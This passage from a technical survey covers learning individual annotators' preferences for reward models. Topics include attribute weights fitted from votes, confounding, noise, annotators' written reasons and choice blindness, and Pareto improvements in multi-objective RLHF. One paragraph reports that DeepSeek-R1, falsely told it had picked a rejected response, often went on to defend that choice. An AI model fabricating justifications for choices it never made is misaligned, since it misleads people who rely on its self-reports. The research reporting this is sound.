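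The method adapts to a new user from a handful of votes, weighting each component by how well it predicts those votes. The formula makes every weight positive, so even a component that favors exactly what the user dislikes gets a small positive weight, and dislike again looks like weak interest.

The method still predicts well. In a test of five kinds of preference, including humour and scientific rigour, a single shared score was 71% accurate. The method reached 90% with five example votes for each kind. Replacing its components with random directions gave 85% with the same base model, so much of the gain came from having many scores to choose from. With a stronger base model, the components raised accuracy from 84% to 93%, while random directions gave 82% or 88%, depending on how the researchers drew them.

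A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on 50 million text sequences and inserted it halfway through a language model. They discarded the later layers, froze the autoencoder, and trained the rest on 80,000 pairwise votes. The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight, and weights can be negative.

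GPT-4o then labelled each feature from texts that activated it. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight. The largest of these models scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the best baseline's 72.5. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

Features like these come closest to what the developer needs, because each is either absent or present and the sign of its weight shows whether it raises or lowers the reward. But the labels are imprecise. The feature labelled as derogatory and offensive also responded to a mild joke about a bartender and sausages, so a negative weight on it could reflect a dislike of insults or of jokes. The model also has one set of weights for everyone. To compare annotators, a developer would have to fit separate weights for each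 person or group, which would be possible for only a small selection of the tens of thousands of features.

*SparseRM* (2025) also uses sparse features but passes them through a multilayer perceptron, a network that can combine them nonlinearly. The same feature can then raise the reward of one response and lower that of another, so it has no single weight whose sign can be compared with an annotator's preference.

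### When attributes move together or are missing

In ordinary responses, detail and length rise together. If every extra point of detail brought exactly one extra point of length, we could estimate only the sum of the two weights from votes. An annotator who likes detail and dislikes length, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, would look the same as one who cares about neither. But the first annotator would prefer a shorter response with the same facts, and the second would have no preference.

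A strong correlation has a milder version of the same effect. For two attributes whose differences have a correlation of ρ, the number of votes needed for a given precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 10 when ρ is 0.95. Broad qualities are often correlated about this strongly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu averaged participants' ratings of 21 chatbots on seven qualities and found a mean correlation of 0.92 between the qualities. Instead of collecting many more votes on similar pairs, it is better to write pairs that break the correlation, such as two responses that give the same facts, one in half as many words as the other.

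Leaving an attribute out of the regression can reverse the sign of the weight on another attribute correlated with it. Suppose an annotator has a weight of 1 on accuracy and −0.3 on length. If longer responses in the dataset tend to be more accurate, by half a point for each point of length, a regression without accuracy will give length a weight of roughly −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. The fitted weight is positive even though the annotator dislikes length, and the interval around it will shrink as votes accumulate.

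The positive average weight on length in PRISM may have this problem. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, even after the analysis accounted for the other measured features. The feature meant to capture factual content, which counted numbers and capitalised words, had almost no relation to perceived factuality. Some people who appear to like length may therefore like the better information they think longer responses contain. Including a poor measure of an attribute does not stop that attribute from biasing the other weights. Single-attribute pairs avoid this bias, provided that the edit also leaves unmeasured qualities unchanged.

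### Noise and habit

Votes reveal weights only in relation to noise. Write q for an annotator's noise scale, so that the chance of choosing the first response is

σ((w · d) / q).

Doubling both the weights and q leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes this ambiguity for noise that varies from prompt to prompt, and the same algebra applies to annotators. If annotator 2 in case 2 were nine times as noisy, the fitted weights would be −0.1 and 0 instead of −0.9 and 0. The annotator would then pick the more detailed response in the probe pair 45% of the time, and a developer could easily mistake the dislike for indifference.

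Noise of this kind shrinks all of a person's weights by the same factor, so it preserves their signs and ratios. A near-zero weight on detail is good evidence of indifference when the same annotator has a large weight on something else. When every weight is near zero, the annotator may be careless, may be indifferent to all the scored attributes, or may care about an attribute that nobody scored. Rescaling the weights to a fixed total, as Shen and colleagues do, makes annotators easier to compare but cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

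Control pairs, in which one response answers the wrong question, can help check for carelessness. If an annotator reliably rejects that response, carelessness is a less likely explanation for the small weights. The control pairs have to require about as much reading as the other pairs, or they will miss annotators who are careless only on long responses.

Stated strength of preference might also determine the noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues study a model in which the winner's lead must exceed a known margin, measured in the same units as the reward. They prove that the margins determine the scale only if no set of response scores could reproduce them as differences. For responses X, Y and Z, scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce margins of 1 for X over Y, 1 for Y over Z and 2 for X over Z, so these margins do not determine the scale. If the margin for X over Z were 1 instead, the three margins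 would determine it. A prompt with only one pair of responses can never satisfy the condition. The proof also assumes that the model's internal comparison scores are known, but real strength labels do not supply them.

Habits are more dangerous than random noise because they can reverse a sign. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds two terms to the usual model, so that the log-odds of a vote for response i over response j are

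attention × (reward of i − reward of j) + default.

The default is whatever the annotator would tend to choose without thinking. The paper proves that for any rewards and any level of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. An annotator who picks the more detailed response 14% of the time might dislike detail, or might skim both responses and choose the shorter one to finish sooner. Showing the responses in random order cancels out the effect of a habit of choosing the first, but not of a habit of choosing the shorter. Asking annotators a question about the content of each response before they vote could show whether the apparent dislike of detail persists.

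### When people want a middling amount

A fixed weight implies that if some detail is good, more is always better. Many people probably want a certain amount and dislike both less and more. An ideal-point model represents this by scoring a response according to its distance from the annotator's ideal t:

r(x) = −k · (x − t)².

Here k is positive and sets how much the distance matters. For two responses a and b, a's lead over b is

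2k · (x_a − x_b) · (t − midpoint of x_a and x_b).

The annotator therefore prefers the more detailed response when the ideal lies above the midpoint of the pair, and the less detailed one when it lies below. Suppose the ideal is 2 and k is 0.45. This annotator picks the more detailed response 86% of the time when the pair has 0 and 2 points of detail, and 39% of the time when it has 2 and 3. For the probe pair from the table, which has 1 and 3 points, the rate is 50% because both responses are equally far from the ideal, so the annotator would look indifferent to detail despite having a definite preference about it.

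The remedy is to use probe pairs at several levels of the attribute x and include x² in the regression. The ideal-point score is a weighted sum of x and x², so under the earlier condition the pairs must differ independently in both terms. A single pair of levels cannot provide this. A negative weight on x² shows that the annotator has an ideal level, and the two weights together give its location.

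Opposition also becomes a matter of degree. If one person's ideal is 1 and another's is 2.5, both want more detail in a response with none and less in a response with 3. They disagree only about responses that score between 1 and 2.5. If the developer fits a single weight to each person, the weights could have opposite signs, have the same sign or be near zero, depending on which responses the developer showed.

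*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user sets an ideal point, made up of target levels for some or all of HelpSteer2's five attributes. The system then picks the response whose scores are closest to that point. A user who is indifferent to an attribute can leave it out of the target. But the remaining attributes all count equally in the distance, so the system can't represent somebody who cares a little about verbosity and a great deal about correctness. It also doesn't learn the targets from votes.

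### Attribute scores written by models

Language models produced the attribute scores in Adams and colleagues' system, some of the scores in Shen and colleagues' study, and the ratings in UltraFeedback, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues used in some of their experiments. Systematic errors in such scores can bias the annotators' estimated weights.

Suppose the scoring model overrates the accuracy of longer responses, adding 0.3 points to the accuracy score for each point of length. An annotator gives accuracy a weight of 1 and is indifferent to length. A regression that predicts this person's votes from the inflated scores will give length a weight of −0.3 to cancel the undeserved credit, so the annotator appears to dislike long responses. The same error affects everyone who cares about accuracy, and the people who care most about it appear to dislike length most. Collecting more votes reduces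 the uncertainty around these estimates but doesn't correct the error.

Developers can look for this error without asking annotators anything. They can take responses whose accuracy people have checked, lengthen them without adding or removing claims, and score both versions with the model. If the accuracy score rises, they can estimate the size of the error and subtract it before fitting weights.

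## What do annotators' written reasons add?

To estimate attribute weights from votes, a developer needs many votes from each person on carefully chosen pairs. Asking people why they voted as they did is cheaper.

### What a reason can settle

Annotator 2 usually picks B over A, either because they care about layout (case 1) or because they dislike detail (case 2). "B is easier to follow" suggests case 1, and "A goes into far too much detail" suggests case 2. If the two cases start out equally likely, another vote on A and B leaves them equally likely. If the annotator instead compares B with a third response, C, picking B raises the probability of case 2 to 66%, and picking C raises the probability of case 1 to 80%. A written reason that identifies the right case 80% of the time does at least as well without anyone having to write C.

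Many reasons are less informative. "B has the better layout" suggests a positive weight on layout but leaves the weight on detail open. In general, praise for the chosen response doesn't show whether the annotator disliked the rejected one or merely found its merits outweighed. A developer could ask about this directly:

"Suppose response A were laid out as well as B, and nothing else changed. Would you still prefer B?"

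The imagined response is C. The annotator should answer yes in case 2. They should answer no in case 1, but only narrowly, because C leads B by just 0.2. It therefore makes sense to offer "about the same" as an answer. Choosing it would suggest that the annotator is indifferent to detail, the only remaining difference between B and C.

A similar question helps when an annotator has two complaints. Someone who writes "A is too long and badly laid out" may dislike the length itself, or the poor layout may have made A feel long. The developer can ask whether the annotator would still object to the length if the layout were fixed.

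These questions are proposals, but Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used a related one in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which studied choices between homes and between films. They asked participants to imagine two options that differed by one step on a single attribute and say which they would prefer. An earlier version, which asked for the best and worst level of each attribute, all else being equal, confused participants. A concrete comparison may therefore work better than a question about detail in general.

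### How developers collect reasons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) contains annotators' written reasons for their judgments on more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair. Each annotator either rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other or rejected both as invalid, then justified the choice in one or two sentences.

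The guidelines influenced both the votes and the reasons. They ranked the qualities to consider, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity. Annotators who found two responses tied had to record a slight preference for the shorter one, so such a vote need not reflect a dislike of length. The guidelines also discouraged first-person statements. An annotator who finds long answers tiring would have to present this as a fault in the response, which makes personal taste harder to recognise.

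The filtering then removed most of the disagreement. As with HelpSteer2, the researchers kept only the three annotations that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. Scores run from −3 to 3 with no zero, and a positive score favours the second response. The table shows how the filtering changes three sets of scores, with disagreement measured as the gap between the highest and lowest.

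| Annotators' scores | After filtering | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | Both dissenting annotations |
| 2, 2, −2 | Pair dropped | The whole pair |
| 1, 1, −1 | Pair kept, with a rounded average of 0 | Nothing, but reward-model training leaves it out |

Since −1 and 1 already differ by 2 points, the three kept annotations can favour different responses only if all three preferences are slight. Their average then rounds to 0, and Wang and colleagues did not train reward models on pairs with an average of 0, so they never used a pair on which the kept annotators chose different winners. A developer who wants to understand splits would find the discarded annotations the most useful. Wang and colleagues had a different goal, and considered large disagreements a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

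They also counted how many of the reasons contained common words associated with each quality. About half mentioned correctness, half mentioned clarity or structure, and 31% mentioned length or detail. These counts don't show what people wanted, because the last group includes both "concise" and "comprehensive". Annotators who didn't mention a quality weren't necessarily indifferent to it, either. In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data, where reasons were more than twice as long, 47% mentioned length or detail, probably because people given more room mention more of what they noticed.

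Meta's Community Alignment dataset is more useful for studying cases where annotators choose differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators chose the best of four responses and explained 44% of their choices. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, and the dataset links each person's choices to one another. A developer could take a prompt where choices differed and check whether some annotators criticized what others praised. But an explanation of why one response was best may not mention the other three.

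Reasons also depend on the responses available. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from one model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a response that favoured traditional values, averaged over the models tested. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Annotators can still ask for something that no response offers. One participant in PRISM complained that the chatbot had asked no questions. A vote between two responses without questions could not show that the participant wanted one, though a better third response might need to include one.

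The format in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) comes closer to showing whether an annotator disliked a response or just liked the other one more. Besides voting and giving a reason, annotators mark whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and describe the fault. If an annotator rejects a response without marking a fault in it, they probably just found the other response better. Faults marked in the chosen response show what to fix. But hardly anyone wants leaks or omissions, so these labels would not reveal opposed tastes. To show those, annotators would need to mark whether qualities such as detail are welcome, unwelcome or unimportant in each response.

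### Stating the criterion before the vote

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reversed the usual order by collecting criteria before judgments. Annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt, and three annotators then judged each pair under a given criterion, with ties allowed. Because the criterion came first, it can't be a justification invented after the vote. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting judgments, which left 3,725 pairs.

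The conflicts suggest that people can disagree even when they are told what to judge by. Such disagreement is hard to explain by differences in how people weigh separate qualities, so the discarded pairs might have helped in studying differences in perception. The remaining labels show which response meets a criterion, but not who cares about that criterion.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach with reward models. They call the missing information a context, which can be a criterion, a scenario or a profile of the user. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is whether it includes nutritional facts and history, and the other is whether it covers the economic impact on the food industry.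 A reward model chose correctly 51% of the time without the criterion, which is about chance, and 87% of the time with it. A model trained on such examples reached 98.5%. The examples were deliberately easy to judge once the criterion was known.

A simple bound explains how this divides the problem. Let Δ be the true lead of one response in the right context c, let D(c) be the lead the model predicts in that context, and let D(g) be its prediction in the context g that it guesses. Then

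|Δ − D(g)| ≤ |Δ − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(g)|.

The first term on the right is the model's error when it knows the context, and the second is the effect of guessing the wrong context. If the first is small, the remaining task is to find the context. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 votes were enough to infer a useful user profile. But a context can be too specific. "The preferred response is B" makes the vote trivial to predict but doesn't help predict the vote on the next pair. A reason such as "B is simply better" has the same problem.

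A criterion also doesn't show what a person would object to. Someone who wants to read about the economics of pineapple pizza may be happy to read about its nutrition as well, in which case one essay could satisfy both criteria. A developer would still have to ask that person whether the extra material makes the essay worse.

### Training on reasons

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added reasons to DPO, the method that trains directly on votes. For each vote, their method minimises

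−log σ(lead of the chosen response) − γ · log P(reason | prompt, responses, vote),

where γ sets how much the reasons count. The language model thus learns to explain each choice as well as to favour the winner. Ordinary DPO needed up to three times as much data to do as well, and with equal data the reasons raised the win rate against the starting model by 8% to 9%.

However, language models wrote these reasons after being told which response had won. Such reasons can help training, but they can't separate our two cases. The prompt, the responses and the vote for B are the same in both, so a model would give the same explanations for both annotators. The model could also introduce a preference that nobody expressed. Just and colleagues observed that the trained model wrote much shorter responses when the reasons mentioned conciseness.

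Some language models will also defend choices they did not make. Wu told 15 models that they had picked the response they had rejected, and asked them to elaborate. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time when its original explanation was still in the conversation, but 51.7% when it had given only its choice. Six other models detected nearly all the false statements either way.

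Reasons from people could add information, but the evidence that they improve training is weak. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of paths taken by a simulated off-road robot. For each preferred path, the annotator also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the vote and the ticked reasons. Some versions also used regularisation to penalise large rewards and sudden changes in reward along a path.

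The researchers then trained robots on the task reward plus the learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Three raters compared the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows each method's average preference rate and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal safely.

| Reward model trained on | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 33.1% (66.7%) | 23.1% (65.0%) |
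| Votes and reasons | 65.4% (73.3%) | 66.6% (68.3%) |
| Votes, with regularisation | 68.3% (75.0%) | 81.8% (81.7%) |
| Votes and reasons, with regularisation | 67.2% (78.3%) | 80.0% (73.3%) |

Adding reasons greatly improved the ratings when the reward model had no regularisation. But regularisation alone did about as well as reasons alone at the lower regularisation weight and better at the higher one, and adding reasons to it did not improve the ratings further. This is plausibly because training on so few votes made the reward model unstable, and either reasons or regularisation steadied it. However, the robots trained with both kept furthest from obstacles on average. The difference from regularisation alone was small relative to the variation between runs at the lower weight, but about twice that variation at the higher weight (2.18 against 2.05).

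The training objective may also have left some of the information in the reasons unused. It trains the model to predict whether an annotator will tick "safe clearance", but it doesn't require paths with more clearance to get a higher reward. A developer fitting a regression with named attributes could use the reasons more directly, for example by counting "A is too detailed" as an extra vote for the less detailed response in a pair that differs only in detail. Whether this extra vote deserves as much weight as a real one depends on how well people know their own reasons.

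### Do people know why they chose?

There is good reason to doubt that annotators' written reasons accurately explain their choices. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

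Choice blindness experiments secretly change the outcome of some choices and then ask people to explain them. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of 15 trials, a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that were true only of the rejected face. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the wording of reasons for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion.

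Wu found the same kind of blindness with chatbot responses, but not all of people's explanations were invented. Of the 200 explanations given after a swap, 21% described the response that had been swapped in, while 34.5% described the one the person had actually chosen. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either ("Good response. I like it"), and in the remaining 9% the person pointed out the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people who don't report a swap may still register it to some extent.

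The 21% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary reasons are false, because annotators normally give reasons without a misleading page prompting them. But a reason that describes the right response may still not be what decided the vote. The swaps show that people can give a convincing reason they didn't act on, so a developer can't use how convincing a reason is to judge whether it decided the vote.

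Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes in a table, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding the many participants who had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

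Participants could have worked out their weights by remembering their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that others can't infer from the choices alone.

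These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. There, the real influence on people's choices was position, which is not a quality of the stockings, whereas Morris and colleagues listed the attributes and varied them openly. Annotators may likewise be able to say whether detail or layout mattered more, without noticing that they tend to pick the first response. But chatbot responses don't come with a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose. For many of the study's attributes, such as kitchen quality and nearby traffic, it is also obvious which direction is better. The study is therefore a weak test of whether people can report the sign of their weight on an attribute like detail, which some people may like and others dislike.

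### Checking reasons against later votes

A developer could test whether annotators' reasons for preferring one chatbot response over another predict their own later votes on pairs that differ in only one attribute. For example, some annotators who rejected a detailed response will have complained about the detail, and others will have given a different reason. A few days later, both groups would vote on two responses to a new prompt that differ only in how detailed they are.

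Suppose half these annotators are like annotator 2 in case 1 and half are like annotator 2 in case 2. They pick the less detailed response 45% and 86% of the time respectively, a gap of 41 percentage points. If a reason identifies the right case with probability p, and errors are equally common in both cases, the expected gap between the groups is

(2p − 1) × 41 points.

Perfect reasons would produce the full 41-point gap, and random ones would produce no gap. With p = 0.8, 78% of those who complained about detail would pick the less detailed response, compared with 53% of the others. With 100 people in each group, that 25-point gap would be almost four times its standard error. In practice the developer wouldn't know the 41-point figure in advance, but a clear gap would still show that the reasons carry information.

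The gap might only show that annotators remember their reasons and vote to match. Half of them should therefore vote on the single-attribute pairs first and give their reasons for the original choice afterwards. It would also help to include observers, as Morris and colleagues did. If another person or a language model, shown only an annotator's original vote, can predict their later votes as well as the written reason does, the reason has added nothing.

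Free-text reasons need some preparation before they can be tested this way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) asks a language model to explain a reward model's preferences in terms of single behaviours that a small edit could add or remove. Annotators' reasons could also be put in these terms. For example, if an annotator writes "A is too detailed", the developer can cut the supporting figures from A and ask the annotator to compare the two versions. If the reason is only "A feels off", the developer would have to ask a follow-up question to know what to edit.

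The follow-up question about an imagined response is worth testing separately, because people may be worse at predicting their reaction to a text than at explaining a choice they have just made. The developer can ask the question first, then write C for a sample of pairs and see whether annotators vote as they predicted. If the predictions are poor, the reasons can still suggest which single-attribute pairs to write. A mistaken reason would then waste a few votes on an irrelevant attribute, but it would not train the reward model on a dislike that annotators don't have.

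## When does a response exist that satisfies both annotators, and can training find it?

Even if a developer knows both annotators' weights exactly, a third response that suits both exists only if some change to a response appeals to both and someone can write a response that makes enough of that change.

### Two conditions

Let w₁ and w₂ be the two annotators' weights and d a change in the attribute scores, such as one more point of layout. The change appeals to annotator 1 if w₁ · d is positive and to annotator 2 if w₂ · d is positive. If neither annotator's weights are all zero, a change that appeals to both exists unless their weights point in exactly opposite directions. Scaling both lists of weights to length 1 and adding them gives such a change. Each annotator's gain is then proportional to 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights, and this is positive for any angle below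 180 degrees. At 180 degrees, any change that appeals to one annotator makes the response worse for the other.

In case 1 of the earlier example, the weights (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are 79 degrees apart. In case 2, (1, 0.1) and (−0.9, 0) are 174 degrees apart, which is nearly opposite. A good enough layout could still satisfy both annotators in principle, because annotator 1 slightly likes a better layout and annotator 2 is indifferent to it. Annotator 2 accepts at most 1 point of detail, so annotator 1 needs another 2.1 from layout to match the 3.1 that response A provides. At 0.1 per point, that would take a layout score of 21, but the scale only goes up to 3.

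The qualities themselves can also limit what is achievable. Brevity and completeness conflict even if nobody dislikes either, because every extra fact takes up words. Suppose these two attributes replace detail and layout, with the weights from case 1, and the two scores of any response add up to at most 4. Responses A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3) both reach that limit. A third response would need scores that add up to at least 5.64 to match what both annotators get from their own choices, so there is no Pareto improvement, even though both annotators value both qualities. A better language model might raise the limit, for example by cutting repetition, so the limit depends on the model as well as the task.

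Improving a quality that both annotators want can sometimes make up for their opposition on another. Suppose case 2 also includes accuracy, with a weight of 1 for both annotators, and A and B each score 1 out of 3 on it. Correcting B so that it scores 3 raises its total for annotator 1 from 2.3 to 4.3, which is above A's 4.1, and annotator 2 also gains 2 points. The corrected B is therefore a Pareto improvement on the pair. The annotators still disagree about detail, and annotator 1 would prefer a corrected A.

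### More than two annotators

For a larger group, Gordan's theorem gives the condition. Either some change appeals to everybody, or there are numbers μ₁, …, μₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that

μ₁w₁ + μ₂w₂ + … + μₙwₙ = 0.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses the theorem to determine when a single set of weights can reproduce a given set of majority preferences.

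With two annotators, the equation means exact opposition, unless one of them cares about nothing. With three, it can hold even if no two are exactly opposed. Suppose their weights on detail and headings are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first and second would both like many more headings with a little more detail, the second and third would both like less detail, and the first and third would both like far fewer headings with a little more detail. But the three annotators' weights add up to (0, 0), so no change appeals to all three, and checking annotators two at a time would miss this.

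A shared change is more likely when there are more attributes. If no annotator's weights are a combination of the others', the equation has no solution, which is usually the case when there are at least as many attributes as annotators. Almost everyone also wants accuracy, which is enough on its own for a shared change if the responses contain errors. But as with the layout score of 21, the required change may be larger than anyone can achieve.

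### Reaching the Pareto front and moving along it

An achievable response is on the Pareto front if no other achievable response is better for one annotator without being worse for another. The table again covers detail and layout in case 1 and adds a compromise, D.

| Response (detail, layout) | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| D (2, 2) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| B (1, 3) | 1.3 | 3.1 |
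| C (3, 3) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the language model cannot write C, and detail and layout can total at most 4, then A, D and B all lie on the front. Replacing A with D moves along the front, so annotator 2 gains 0.9 and annotator 1 loses 0.9. If the model can write C, the other three are below the front, and replacing any of them with C makes both annotators better off. A control that lets users ask for more detail or better layout may be useful, but by itself it only moves responses along the front.

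### Training on several rewards

Multi-objective RLHF keeps a separate reward for each objective instead of combining them in one reward model. Each response gets a list of K rewards, and J_k stands for the average reward on objective k, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The usual method chooses a weight for each objective and maximises

w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_K J_K.

Here the developer chooses the weights, which set how much each objective counts. Training once for each set of weights produces several policies, which are language models with different rules for choosing responses. It takes less compute to train one policy that receives the desired weights or rewards in its prompt.

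Maximizing a weighted sum of the annotators' scores can miss a balanced response. Suppose the only alternatives to A and B give each annotator 2 points or less. With equal weights, A and B both total 2.2, and with any other weights one of them totals more. The balanced response therefore never comes first, even though neither A nor B is better than it for both annotators. A policy that tosses a coin between A and B gives each annotator 2.2 on average, but each response it produces leaves one of them with 1.3.

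Training can also get stuck before it reaches the front. It proceeds in small steps and stops when the steps that would improve different objectives cancel out, even if a better policy lies further away. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Beyond Compromise* with a method called Pareto-Lenient Consensus.

1. The language model writes responses, and a reward model for each objective scores them.
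2. For each token (a word or part of a word), the method estimates an advantage on every objective, which is how much better or worse the outcome looks than expected.
3. If the advantage on one objective is negative, the method adds up the weighted advantages on the others and rescales the total. Call the result S.
4. If S is positive, the method multiplies the negative advantage by 2σ(−S/τ), a number between 0 and 1. The constant τ sets how quickly this factor falls as S grows.
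5. The method adds up the weighted advantages and updates the language model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1.2 for harmlessness. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.1, so training makes the token less likely. With τ = 0.05, the new method reduces the harmlessness penalty almost to zero, so the sum becomes about 0.5 and training makes the token more likely. The method accepts a temporary loss on one objective in the hope of reaching a policy that is better on both.

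Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF with equal weights on the two objectives. The table compares their method with three others. A language model judged the responses, and the reward models used in training also scored them.

| Method | Helpfulness, judge | Harmlessness, judge | Helpfulness, reward | Harmlessness, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |
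| GAPO, which seeks steps that help every objective | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| RiC, which puts reward information in the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| Rewarded Soups, which merges separately trained models | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |

The new method did better than the other three on both objectives, so it got closer to the front rather than just reaching a different point along it. Without step 4, training amounts to using an ordinary weighted sum, and it levelled off at lower rewards. There was still a trade-off, since one of the models trained on a single reward scored 1.12 for harmlessness.

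In an experiment with humour and helpfulness, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the humour reward from 0.97 to 1.69 but lowered the helpfulness reward from 1.71 to 0.83, which is roughly a move along the front. At τ = 0.5 the rewards were 1.15 and 0.51, so lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.05 improved both. The total reward rose again at τ = 1, which suggests that some of these differences come from chance variation between training runs.

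The theory behind the method is less convincing than the results. Tan and colleagues call a point a trap if the weighted steps cancel out and the other objectives could still improve substantially if one got worse. But policies on the front also meet this definition whenever the objectives conflict, so it does not distinguish a trap from a policy that cannot be improved without a trade-off. Step 4 also ignores the size of the loss, so in the example above, a harmlessness advantage of −10 would get the same factor as −1.2. If the objectives were the two annotators' scores in case 2, the method could repeatedly discount annotator 2's dislike of detail because detail raises annotator 1's score.

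### Training on pairs without a conflict

Another approach is to choose the training data so that it contains few trade-offs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, start with pairs that each have a winner on one aspect, such as truthfulness. They train a small reward model for each aspect and use it to predict the winner's lead on pairs labelled for other aspects. A pair's preference divergence is

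−(sum of the winner's predicted leads on the other aspects).

If A is labeled better than B on detail but B leads by 2 points on layout, the divergence is +2 before rescaling. The divergence is negative when one response beats the other on every aspect. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values and trains on them with DPO. In UltraFeedback, nearly 30% of the samples contained a conflict between aspects. Training on the selected pairs consistently outperformed training on the full dataset, even with only 30% of the data.

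In each pair it keeps, one response is better in every respect, so training on these pairs should push the language model towards the front. But Zhang and colleagues treat conflicts mainly as faults in the data, and the method tends to discard pairs like A and B. It therefore doesn't help a developer decide who should get which response when no third one suits both annotators. The method also assumes that more of every aspect is better, which is false for annotator 2 in case 2.

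### When the reward model contradicts everybody

Training can also miss a response that every annotator would prefer, because the reward model ranks it too low. Suppose two thirds of annotators put a weight of 0.5 on detail and 1 on accuracy, and the other third put −1 on detail and 0.5 on accuracy, so they all value accuracy but disagree about detail. They compare responses P, Q and R, and always choose the one they score higher. The developer then fits a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the two attributes and uses it to score a new response, S.

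| Response (detail, accuracy) | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (3, 1) | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1.40 |
| Q (2, 1) | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.94 |
| R (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.47 |
| S (1, 3) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

P beats Q, Q beats R and P beats R, each by two votes to one. The rewards that best fit these votes are equally spaced, and the only weights that produce them are 0.47 on detail and 0 on accuracy. S therefore ties with R for last place, although both groups prefer S to everything else.

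In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that this can happen even with a pair that all the annotators have compared. Their proof adds near-copies of the responses. Suppose the example also includes a copy of R with 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more accuracy. Every annotator chooses the copy over R, but the fitted weights become about 0.33 on detail and 0.21 on accuracy, so the reward model scores the copy slightly below R. Ranking the two responses wrongly barely worsens the fit because they are so similar. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and other convex losses if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, but the result holds once it is corrected.

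The proof assumes annotators never make random errors, but such errors would help in this example. If the annotators voted according to the Bradley-Terry model, strong preferences would produce more consistent votes than weak ones. With enough votes on P, Q and R, the fitted weights would be about −0.02 on detail and 0.69 on accuracy, and S would rank first. The theorem shows that a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference, but not that this happens often.

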